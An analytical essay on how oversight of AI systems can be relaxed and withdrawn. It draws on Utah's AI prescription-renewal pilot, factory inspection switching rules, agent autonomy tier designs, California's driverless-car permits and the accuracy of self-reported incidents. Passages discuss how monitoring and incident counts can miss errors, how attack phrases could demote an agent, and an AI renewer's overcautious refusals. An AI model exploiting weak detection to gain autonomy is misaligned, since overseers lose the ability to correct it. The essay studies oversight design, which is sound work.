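ETOPS has an advantage that few AI deployments share. A single engine shutdown is survivable, crews always notice it, and regulators can use the shutdown rate to calculate the risk of losing both engines. Engines also accumulate hours on short flights over land, so regulators could collect most of the evidence before allowing flights far from an airport.

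The arithmetic assumes that the engines fail independently. In August 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 with 306 people on board developed a fuel leak over the Atlantic after faulty maintenance on one engine. The crew misdiagnosed the problem and fed fuel from the good side to the leaking one, and both engines stopped. The aircraft glided to the Azores and everyone survived. A low shutdown rate does not protect against that kind of failure, so ETOPS also has rules on matters such as maintenance, and discourages having one mechanic do the same job on both engines before a flight. Copies of an AI model are even less likely than engines to fail independently.

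In 1995 the FAA let the Boeing 777 skip the lower limits and start at 180 minutes, based on its design and an extensive test programme, before it had carried a paying passenger. Approval before release, followed by monitoring, worked well for the 777, but Boeing could test the engines for the failures that mattered, and engineers understood how those failures happened.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

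The fullest public example of relaxing oversight of an AI system in steps comes from Utah, where the company Doctronic has a system that renews existing prescriptions. The system checks the patient's identity and the drug label, looks up the pharmacy record, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It then recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

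State law would normally reserve that decision for a licensed clinician. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with the relevant regulator to suspend a rule temporarily so that the state can study what happens. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which has signatures from October 2025 despite its title, sets out three phases.

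| Phase | Cases covered | What doctors review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Every decision | Before the prescription reaches a pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Every decision | Afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

So Utah delays the checks first and makes them less frequent later. In phase two, doctors can no longer stop a wrong renewal beforehand, but they still review every renewal afterwards. A short delay carries little risk for many of the drugs on the list. A doctor who spots a poor choice of blood pressure tablet the next day can phone the patient before it does much harm, but a missed interaction with a blood thinner leaves less time to act.

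Phase three is a much bigger step. Suppose the system handles 2,500 renewals a month and 1% of them are wrong. Doctors reviewing 5% would read 125 cases and expect to find one or two of the 25 errors. The agreement does add other checks, including quarterly analysis of the cases the system passed to doctors. Pharmacists can also see from the label that a renewal came from an AI system, and can refer any renewal to a company doctor.

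Published accounts differ on how the phases work. Fortune (2026) reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, and 10% of interactions after that. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two. The signed agreement, however, counts 250 patients across all drugs, and its phase two review covers every decision for the next 1,000 patients.

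The state later changed how it counts prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, once the company has filled 250 prescriptions within that group, and the office still has to approve the move. The FAQ doesn't date the change or mention any change to what doctors review in phase two.

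Counting by group is an improvement because, under the original rule, the system could have reached phase two based only on allergy tablets and vitamin D, then started sending out blood thinners without prior review. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so if those are the groups, the whole list would need at least 2,250 prescriptions instead of 250 patients. Groups with few patients will stay under full review the longest, which is sensible for risky drugs but only causes delay for the others.

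### A benchmark without a number

Under the agreement, Doctronic will measure its performance against benchmarks. In phase one, these are the share of eligible requests that the AI approves, the rate at which doctors agree with it, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. Later phases add how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, then patient satisfaction and speed. The agreement gives no figure for any of these benchmarks.

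So nobody could tell from the agreement whether the system had earned phase two. The 250 cases only measure exposure, and even 250 without an error would leave an upper confidence bound of about 1.2% on the error rate. The state has plenty of power, because the office can refuse to approve the move and either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason, but it has not committed to a threshold. In the FAQ's stricter general account of clinical pilots, a tool ordinarily "has to meet a numeric agreement rate" before it moves to lighter monitoring.

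Utah has set agreement thresholds for other pilots. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medication, needs doctors to agree with more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. According to the FAQ, two newer pilots that go beyond renewals need at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", the cases that the system must always pass to a person.

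The two newer pilots have a lower threshold than Legion's, which seems odd because their systems have more responsibility. Nolla Health's may diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, and Expect Fitness's may assess patients and set physiotherapy exercises, whereas Legion's only continues what a clinician has already prescribed. But the newer pilots have stronger protection in other respects. Two independent doctors must approve every prescription in the first stage, and a severe adverse event pauses the autonomous pathway and brings back full review. Their rule on hard stops may also matter more than the agreement rate, because missing a pregnancy is a different kind of error from choosing a cream that the doctor would not have chosen.

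### The first five months

Doctronic's tool went live around the start of 2026, and results from its first five months came out in May. Fierce Healthcare reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor then reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

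The 97% is the less informative number, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned. A second review could therefore turn a disagreement into an agreement, but never the reverse. If second doctors had also read the renewals that the first doctors approved, and had objected to 5% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 86% of the recommendations. The 97% is still some evidence that many of the first doctors' objections were matters of taste.

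Doctors agreed with 69% of the system's refusals on clinical grounds and thought the other 31% were overly cautious. If all its refusals were on clinical grounds, doctors agreed with about 85% of its decisions overall. Doctronic would have failed Legion's 98% threshold on any of these figures, but the two companies' drugs and patients differ, and needlessly referring a patient to a doctor is a much safer mistake than wrongly renewing a prescription.

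Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to the overcautious cases. That would help patients waiting for a routine refill. It would also make the existing record less useful, because the 91% describes a more cautious system than the one that would enter phase two. Some of the newly approved cases would be ones that the old version had treated as doubtful.

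The record is limited in a more basic way, because the doctors judged, based on the information the AI had collected, whether each renewal was appropriate. If the AI fails to ask about a new symptom, or a patient doesn't mention a kidney problem, the doctor reading the conversation won't know about it either. The AI and the doctor will both approve the renewal, and the case will count as an agreement.

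The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) compares the pharmacy database that Doctronic consults with a full medical record. The database lists the drugs a patient has collected, but a full record may also contain blood tests, new diagnoses, reactions to earlier medicines and a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The office concedes that such information matters most for long-term conditions, the kind the pilot treats.

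Even so, the office decided not to require access to a full record. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and ask for a reason if they decline both. It argued mainly that ordinary practice is no better. Clinicians covering for a colleague often approve refills from a queue without reviewing each one closely, and Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill from the pharmacy record alone. By one estimate, 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude many of them. This is a fair defence of the pilot as a service, but a weaker defence of the agreement rate as a measure of safety, because an error that ordinary practice also misses will still harm the patient.

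The memo also recommends removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it recommends screening questions about bleeding before each refill, a doctor's visit at around 90 days, and up-to-date laboratory results. The call for laboratory results is in tension with an earlier passage in the memo, which says the list excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. According to the FAQ, flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, have since come off the list. Expert advice prompted these changes, which did not depend on a rise in the pilot's incident rate.

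### Who checked the results, and who objected

The doctors who reviewed the cases worked for Doctronic. They had no obvious reason to endanger patients, but their employer wanted to reach phase two, which depended on the agreement rate. The state has begun an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, lists third-party validation of the reported data among the pilot's improvements.

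According to the slides, reviewers also agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is a better standard than a fixed percentage because it allows for cases on which reasonable doctors differ. If two doctors agree on 91% of renewals, a system that performed exactly like a good doctor would produce about 22 disagreements in 250 cases, but Legion's rule allows only four. Doctors may disagree less about psychiatric maintenance drugs. If they don't, the surest way for a company to pass would be to use reviewers who go along with whatever the AI recommends.

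About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that the reported disagreements ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The lack of serious incidents is reassuring about the arrangement as a whole, but a doctor was approving every prescription at the time, so it is weak evidence of what the AI would do alone.

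The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had already called for the immediate suspension of the programme, on 20 April 2026. The board had learned of the pilot only after the system was live. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision that requires somebody to consider whether the dose is still right and the drug still works. It warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may spend months or years on the wrong treatment.

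The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the pilot was already operating at the standard of care because it was in phase one, with a licensed doctor reviewing every renewal. The department described phase two as review soon after a prescription is issued, which matches the signed agreement. It also invited the board to look at the data and help assess future proposals.

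The reply is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, provided the doctors were reviewing carefully. It doesn't address the board's larger worry about the later phases. The case for continuing rested on full review, but the pilot is meant to test whether full review can end. The state promised that the company would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two, but didn't define the term. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) also wrote to the board, urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

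Doctronic was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare described the May results. Its first term ran until October 2026, and according to the FAQ, the pilot continues after that only if the office approves. The FAQ lists no extension and no move to phase two for any group of drugs. If the pilot ended in phase one, it would have tested an AI system that assists doctors and produced no evidence about one that prescribes alone.

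In early October the state approved three more health pilots, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medication without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). Each company starts under supervision, so the state isn't giving newcomers credit for Doctronic's record. But it is expanding what AI may do before any published results have come from a system working without prior review.

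### Users who stop approving each step

Most relaxation of oversight happens without an agreement or a regulator. People who use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can approve its actions one at a time or let it carry on without asking. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users auto-approved all its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

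Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, and it resembles Utah's move from prior review to later checks. But part of the increase may occur simply because users who approve every action can refuse a bad one when asked, while users who have turned off approval requests have to interrupt to stop it.

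The figures compare people with different amounts of experience, so we can't conclude from them that a good record made users trust the agent. Users who had bad experiences with the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group. Others may have grown tired of the prompts. The model also improved over the period, and a user might reasonably check a better model less.

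Few of these users were probably counting incidents against a threshold. Someone who has watched an agent work for 200 sessions has a record of sorts, but people remember a deleted file more readily than a subtle bug, and the record omits bugs that nobody has found. Switching to full automatic approval is also a large step, because it covers destructive commands as well as harmless ones. A more careful user could let the agent run tests without asking but still require approval for anything that deletes files or affects a live system. Each new permission would then be a small relaxation supported by its own record.

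## Withdrawing reduced oversight and giving it back

Relaxing oversight is safe only if people can restore it before the system does much harm. The refund shop restores full approval after any month with an error rate above 0.2% and lifts it after two months below that rate. Other rules could use a different measure, threshold, time period or level of oversight.

The trigger could be one grave event instead of a rate. A rate suits small, frequent errors, but a single $40,000 refund to someone who returned nothing is reason enough to pause and investigate. Withdrawal could be automatic, or a manager could decide. An automatic rule is harder to dispute, but a faulty data feed can also trigger it. The shop could return to full approval, check half of the refunds, or require approval only for disputes. Before relaxing oversight again, it could require a period of good results, evidence that someone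 had fixed the cause, a manager's consent, or a combination of these.

### Switching rules in factory inspection

Buyers of manufactured goods have had such rules for decades. A buyer who receives parts in batches can inspect a random sample from each batch and use the result to accept or reject the whole batch. Under the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), known as MIL-STD-105E, the buyer also makes inspection stricter or lighter depending on the results for the supplier's recent batches. The department cancelled the standard in 1995 and referred buyers to civilian ones, according to EverySpec's *MIL-STD-105E (NOTICE 1)* (1995). The international equivalent, ISO 2859-1, has the same three levels: normal inspection, tightened inspection with a stricter limit on defects, and reduced inspection with a smaller sample.

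The software company IFS's *Acceptance Sampling* explains the 1999 edition with an example. An inspector takes 125 items from a lot and accepts the lot if at most two are defective. A lot that would also have passed a limit one step stricter, here at most one defective item, adds three points to a "switching score". A lot with two defective items still passes but resets the score to zero. At 30 points, which takes ten lots in a row with at most one defective item each, the supplier can move to reduced inspection if production is steady and the responsible authority agrees.

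A supplier loses reduced inspection after a single rejected lot. Under normal inspection, two rejections within five consecutive lots move the supplier to tightened inspection, and five acceptances in a row return it to normal. If five lots fail under tightened inspection, the scheme stops until quality improves.

| Lots | Inspection | Results | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Normal | At most one defective item in each sample | The score reaches 30, and inspection becomes reduced |
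| 11–16 | Reduced | Five accepted, then one rejected | Inspection returns to normal, and the score to zero |
| 17–24 | Normal | Lots 22 and 24 rejected | Inspection becomes tightened |
| 25–32 | Tightened | Lots 25 and 27 rejected, then five accepted | Inspection returns to normal |
| 33–42 | Normal | At most one defective item in each sample | Inspection becomes reduced again |

The supplier earned reduced inspection in ten lots, lost it in one and needed 26 to get it back. Earning reduced inspection is also harder than getting lots accepted. A supplier exactly at this example's quality limit of 0.65% defective will have about 95% of its lots accepted, but has only an 11% chance that its first ten lots all earn points. With a defect rate of 0.2%, that chance is 77%.

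The two directions also differ in who decides. The current edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), describes tightened inspection as automatic protection for the consumer, and lighter inspection as an incentive that the authority may choose to offer. The military standard had a further safeguard. If the result from a reduced sample fell between acceptance and rejection, the buyer accepted the lot but returned to normal inspection for the next one. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999) removed that middle result. This is unfortunate for earned autonomy, because the middle result allowed oversight to be restored when there was doubt, without anyone having to prove a failure.

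The 2026 edition adds skip-lot inspection, in which the buyer leaves some lots uninspected. In the earlier version that IFS describes, a bad lot interrupts the skipping, and the supplier has six lots in which to requalify. Skipping then resumes, but the buyer inspects a larger share of lots than before. The refund shop could restore reduced oversight partially in the same way, by moving from requiring approval for every refund to checking half of them before it returned to checking a tenth.

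Some features of factory inspection don't carry over. The buyer can hold a batch until the sample passes, whereas most of the agent's refunds go out unchecked. The military standard also excludes defect rates below 0.01%, so it doesn't help with rare disasters. But ISO applies its rules separately to each production process, and a company could treat a new version of a model as a new process, starting with a score of zero.

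### Separate limits, and how quickly to react

If the same error limit decides when an agent gains reduced oversight and when it loses it, chance will keep changing the agent's status. Suppose employees read every refund the morning after it goes out, so the shop has 10,000 results a month, and the agent's true error rate is 0.2%. If the shop reduced oversight after each month with 20 errors or fewer and restored full approval after each month with more, the agent's status would change about six times a year. If the agent instead needed a month with 12 errors or fewer to gain reduced oversight, and still lost it after a month with more than 20, its status would change less than once a year, and it would be under full approval over 90% of the time. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% would meet the 12-error limit in most months and would lose reduced oversight by chance about once in 50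 years.

The speed of withdrawal involves a different trade-off. Suppose the employee checks a random tenth of the shop's refunds and catches every error in that sample, and the agent's usual error rate is 0.1%. At the start of a month, a bad update raises the rate to 2%.

| Errors in a month's sample that bring back full approval | Chance of a false alarm in a normal month | Average time to react to the bad update | Wrong refunds paid by then |
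|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1.5 days | 9 |
| 3 | 8% | 4.5 days | 27 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 7.5 days | 45 |

A false alarm means two months of full approval, which costs about $12,000 in extra labour. Reacting at three errors instead of five would therefore cost around $11,000 a year in false alarms, and would save 18 wrong refunds, or $720, each time the agent really got worse. The agent would have to get worse about 15 times a year to justify the quicker trigger. If a wrong refund cost $4,000 instead of $40, the quicker trigger would be justified even if the agent got worse only once every six years.

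A quick trigger is less disruptive if the first response is mild. After one error, the shop could check half of the refunds for a week, and return to full approval only if more errors turned up. It could also keep a separate trigger for any single error above a certain size. The two-quarter rule in EU payments law has neither a milder first response nor a separate trigger for large errors.

### Automatic demotion in designs for AI agents

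Several designs from 2026 make an agent's autonomy easier to lose than to gain. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, describes automatic demotion when a measure crosses its limit, for example after a model upgrade. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) lets a system reduce an agent's autonomy without anyone's permission but requires a person to authorise each increase.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give the rule in most detail. Their agent learns one professional's way of working and earns autonomy separately for each skill. It begins by observing, then drafts in isolation, then proposes work for approval, and finally acts alone under monitoring. The main measure is the correction rate over a window *W* of consecutive outputs:

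*ρ*(*W*) = outputs that a person corrected ÷ all outputs in *W*

After the observation stage, promotion requires all of the following:

- *ρ*(*W*ₜ) < *ρ*(*W*ₜ₋₃), so the agent needs less correction than it did three windows earlier;
- *ρ*(*W*ₜ) ≤ *τ*, where *τ* is the highest acceptable correction rate;
- a sufficient share of outputs with acceptable scores, if the organisation has a validated automatic scorer;
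- a person's recorded authorisation.

Demotion requires no one's consent and happens when *ρ*(*W*) exceeds a separate limit, or when the system is too uncertain because its inputs are unfamiliar. To regain the skill, the agent must meet all the conditions for promotion again and receive a new authorisation.

Taken literally, Weber and Taneja's first condition requires evidence that an agent has improved. An agent that has never needed a correction can't improve on zero, so it can never be promoted, while one that recently needed many corrections and now needs few passes easily. For a system that is already good, a low and steady rate should be enough.

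The demotion rule has a more serious weakness. Corrections become rare once the agent acts alone, whether or not its work is good. Weber and Taneja recognise that few corrections can be a sign of careless review, and recommend occasionally planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The shop would need to do the same, or keep reviewing a random sample of the agent's work, for automatic demotion to be much of a safeguard.

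Their pilot doesn't test any of this, because no agent gained or lost autonomy in it. It used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, with one language model writing answers and another scoring them. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system studied the professional's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and returned to 0.957 when the system switched to a different way of generating answers. The pilot covered one body of material, reported no confidence intervals, and scored the answers before any human had corrected them.

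*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon Web Services, instead describes a design that scores an agent from 0 to 100 over its latest 50 actions. The score combines accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency.

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list information |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
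| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with checks only afterwards |

To enter a tier, an agent must score at least five points above the tier's minimum for the whole window. It then stays until its score falls below the minimum. It also loses a tier immediately if its safety score falls below a separate floor or if the system detects an attempt to hijack it with hidden instructions. The floor matters because safety makes up only a fifth of the total score. An agent with 60 for safety and 100 for everything else would score 92, enough to stay fully autonomous.

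Fifty actions are very few, because even with no errors the upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 6%, thirty times the refund shop's threshold. At the top tier, people check the agent's work only after it has acted. Immediate demotion makes sense for an agent that really has been hijacked, but it also gives outsiders some influence over the agent's tier. A customer who pasted a well-known attack phrase into a refund request might send the agent down a tier without having fooled it.

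When AWS's system withdraws reduced oversight, it changes the agent's tier and reinstalls the agent's last stable version. An emergency stop can also block every tool, typically within seconds. These controls run outside the agent's own software, so they don't depend on its cooperation.

Both designs react to what the agent has done. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes also withdrawing authority when the evidence behind it stops applying. A trading agent might have earned reduced oversight in calm markets. If prices became volatile, the system would lower the agent's trading limits or require human approval, even if the agent had made no mistakes. New evidence could restore its authority, up to a ceiling set by whoever is responsible for the agent.

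This proposal also covers actions that have been approved but not yet carried out. Suppose the system approves an order under version 41 of the agent's permissions, and a narrower version 42 takes effect while the order waits in a queue. The system rejects the old approval just before the order executes, and the order needs a new one. Without this check, the refund shop might resume full approval at noon and still send out hundreds of previously approved payments at midnight. Shajari tested the design only on scripted scenarios with a simulated broker, so it describes how withdrawal could work, but there is little evidence yet on whether it reduces harm.

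### Whether past incidents forecast later ones

Bringing oversight back after an incident makes most sense if incidents come in runs. If each were an independent accident, one error would say little about the next hour's work. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, tested this on records of AI agents at work. They used a Hawkes model, in which every incident temporarily raises the expected rate of further incidents:

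*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *φ*(*t* − *tᵢ*)

Here *λ* is the incident rate at time *t*, *μ* is the rate without recent incidents, and *φ* is the extra risk from an incident at time *tᵢ*, which fades over time. The full model has separate terms for two kinds of incident, mistaken beliefs about the project and faulty actions, and either kind can raise the risk of the other.

They compared forecasts with and without this history. One dataset contained 163 sessions of coding agents, and they held back 78 of these, with 52 incidents, to test the forecasts. The other covered 950 runs of multi-step tasks, with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions. History improved the forecasts in both datasets, and the 90% intervals for the gain excluded zero. The gain in the second dataset was modest, roughly equivalent to giving each failure 15% more probability than the forecast without history did.

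Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. The incident labels were provisional, and the researchers had already tried other versions of the model before choosing the final test. A run of errors can also have a common cause, such as an unusually hard task, so the results don't show that one error causes the next. This hardly matters for a revocation rule, because a warning is useful whatever its cause. The more important limit is that the data concern errors within a session or task. They support checking an agent more closely for the few minutes after a mistake, but they don't show whether a bad month predicts another.

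The researchers then trained a program to decide when a person should take over in a simulated project. The program did better than leaving either the AI or the person in charge throughout. When they raised the strength of the link between incidents from half to one and a half times its normal level, human control rose from 0.9% to 73.6% of the time in projects that began with the AI in charge. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level cut human control from 76% to 14%. A higher fee for each handover made the program stay longer with whoever had started. The same reasoning supports separate limits for entry and exit. But the simulated supervisor sees every incident immediately. If detection were slow, errors would pile up before anyone took over, and a policy that waits for incidents would look worse.

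### California's permits for driverless cars

California has given its regulator more ways to withdraw autonomy than simple suspension. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the rules, which were adopted in April 2026. Companies must test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can offer a commercial service. Each test stage requires 50,000 miles of driving for cars and other light vehicles, and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles and operations are safe.

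The mileage alone is weak evidence of safety. After 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the upper bound on the injury-crash rate is still 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. The permit therefore depends mostly on the safety case and the regulator's judgment. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can revoke a permit over an "unreasonable risk", but the law firm Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) points out that the rules don't define this term. A company must also get its permit modified before making any of seven kinds of change, such as adding a new level of automation, and must meet further mileage and safety-case requirements to do so.

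The milder powers are probably more useful. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. Local emergency officials can order cars out of an area, and the company must then direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations or speed, or the weather it drives in, instead of fully suspending the company, as it did with Waymo's rival Cruise in 2023.

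The California DMV used its power to restrict where cars operate on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. The DMV said that such incursions kept recurring despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the incidents near the Highway 101 site had caused no injuries or collisions. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the restriction covers both Waymo's commercial permit and its driverless-testing permit. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* says it will last until the company corrects the problems.

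The regulator acted on near misses and rule breaches, and limited its response to the roads where they happened. No crash rate would have triggered this decision, because Waymo's injury rate is far below the human benchmark and a car that drives into a road-works closure without hitting anyone doesn't raise it. The drawback of that discretion is that Waymo has no published figure to meet before it can return. The company then paused freeway driving in the rest of the country too (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It had used freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, so most of its service could continue, which made the restriction much easier to impose and accept than a full suspension.

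### When the old oversight no longer exists

Waymo's cars can go back to ordinary streets, but the refund shop can return to full approval only if it has enough reviewers, and it may have given them other work. Full approval takes two full-time reviewers. If only one is available on the day the shop withdraws the agent's autonomy, either that person will have one minute for each refund instead of two, or half of the customers will have to wait.

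The remaining reviewers may also have become worse at the job. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopies at clinics that introduced AI to help spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Afterwards, doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so differences in patients or effort might explain part of the fall. Randomised trials by Liu and co-authors, described in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), give firmer evidence of cause. People who had worked on fractions with an AI assistant solved 57% of the test problems after the researchers removed it without warning, compared with 73% for people who had never had one. But a short exercise in fractions is very different from an experienced reviewer losing skill over years.

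Gan and Gan also model why an organisation might let this happen knowingly. In their example, people check work with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails. With the best checker, the organisation catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, so practice seems a waste of money, but only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With a weaker checker, it catches 86.8% in normal times, keeps its people in practice, and still catches 75% when the checker first fails. The figures depend on invented inputs, but the incentive to skip practice is real. This is a problem for earned autonomy, because the agents with the best records will tend to have the least practised reviewers.

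Retraining people after a failure comes too late to help at first. If training takes four months to have an effect and reviewers lose a tenth of their skill each month, the organisation needs 37% more skill than the minimum when the failure happens. *AI Debris* (2026) makes the related point that removing an AI system doesn't bring back the human ability it displaced.

Some industries address this by requiring practice. A licensed operator of an American nuclear reactor must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. People can meet such rules without practising the skill that matters. In 2016 government auditors found that the US aviation regulator was not in a good position to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

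The refund shop could return to full approval for one day a month, which would take about eleven hours and cost $220. If it planted some known errors, it would also learn what share of errors its reviewers catch. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly suggests deliberately giving people some tasks that an AI could do, to maintain their skills. In Gan and Gan's illustration, keeping enough skill in reserve to catch half of all errors during any failure added about 15% to costs with the best checker and nothing with the weaker ones.

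Practice doesn't help much if customers have come to depend on the agent. Suppose its speed lets the shop grow to 30,000 refunds a month. Having people approve every refund would then take 1,000 hours a month, the work of about six people, and the manager who has to order it will find reasons to wait. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking an agent's authority should cancel every credential derived from it, including those of any agents working under it. That would make an agent easy to stop, but the paper also cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's observation that stopping one may be impractical if it would cause a large economic loss.

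An expiry date helps with the manager's reluctance, because full oversight returns unless someone makes the case for keeping it reduced. Utah's agreement with Doctronic had an expiry date. But if the reviewers are gone, refusing a renewal is as hard as revoking, and the renewal may become a formality. Staggering the dates would make refusal more realistic. If permission for a different kind of refund lapsed each month, the shop would never have to restore full approval for all of them at once.

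No revocation rule can reverse an action the agent has already taken. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how recoverable they are, and its default setting asks for approval for actions in the three least recoverable classes. Recovery is often less complete than it looks. Restoring an old copy of a file may erase a colleague's later work, and people who read a message before the agent deleted it still know what it said. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) concludes that the harder an action is to repair, the more review it needs beforehand. A good record on refunds, which the shop can sometimes recover, therefore doesn't justify letting the agent delete customer accounts unsupervised.

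For actions in between, a cap on exposure limits the damage while people are still finding out that something is wrong:

greatest loss before withdrawal = daily cap × days until full oversight returns × loss per action

Suppose the agent may pay at most 400 refunds a day without approval, at $40 each. If the shop needs three days to notice a problem and one more to bring back its reviewers, it can lose at most $64,000. That limit stays the same even if word spreads and ten times as many people apply. Keeping trained reviewers in reserve could save the shop up to $16,000 for each day it would otherwise spend finding them.

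## When the supervised party reports its own incidents

An organisation can end reduced oversight only in response to recorded incidents, and the person recording them often works for the company that benefits from lighter oversight. The fourth premise is that the incident count is accurate, but the count can be badly wrong even if everyone reports honestly.

### Fewer errors, or fewer errors noticed

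If nobody reports incidents that didn't happen, then:

recorded incident rate = true incident rate × detection rate

The record alone can't show which of the two has changed. The table gives four possible months at the refund shop, each with 10,000 refunds.

| What happened | Wrong refunds | Detection rate | Recorded errors | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 24 | 100% | 24 | 0.24% |
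| The agent improves | 12 | 100% | 12 | 0.12% |
| Detection gets worse | 24 | 50% | 12 | 0.12% |
| Both get worse | 48 | 25% | 12 | 0.12% |

Twelve recorded errors give an upper confidence bound of about 0.19%, so the agent passes the shop's test in the last three cases, though it should pass in only one. A longer record would only make the owner more confident in the wrong error rate. After ten months with half of the errors undetected, the shop would have 120 recorded errors in 100,000 refunds and an upper bound of 0.14%, while the true rate would still be 0.24%.

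If the shop knew its detection rate, it could divide the bound by that rate. At 50% detection, the bound for twelve recorded errors would be about 0.39%, and the agent could pass with at most four recorded errors. But few organisations know how many errors they miss.

Reducing oversight lowers the detection rate even if everyone is honest. Suppose the agent makes twelve errors a month, the employee spots eleven of every twelve in the refunds they check, and customers report a quarter of the errors that reach them. When the employee checks every refund, the shop records about eleven errors a month. When the employee checks only a tenth of refunds, it records about four, mostly from customers. The agent seems to make only a third as many errors as before, which might persuade the owner to relax oversight further. With so few refunds checked, the agent could make about 35 errors a month before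 the shop recorded eleven again.

The shop can avoid this by dividing the number of errors found in the random sample by the number of refunds in it. That rate doesn't fall when the sample shrinks, although it becomes less precise and still depends on how well the employee checks.

Approval fatigue can therefore make a bad agent look good. If the agent makes 30 errors a month and the employee's catch rate slips from 90% to 40%, corrections fall from 27 to 12. The recorded rate drops from 0.27%, which fails the shop's test, to 0.12%, which passes. The agent would then earn reduced oversight even though the number of wrong refunds reaching customers had risen from 3 to 18. Some reviewers also have a reason to agree with the AI, like the doctors in Utah who checked Doctronic's renewals while working for Doctronic.

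### Workplaces that report their own injuries

Since 1982 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run the Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt workplaces with low injury rates and good safety management from routine inspections. OSHA still inspects after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint. Otherwise, it visits sites at the top level, Star, every three to five years, and between visits it relies on the injury rates that employers report each year.

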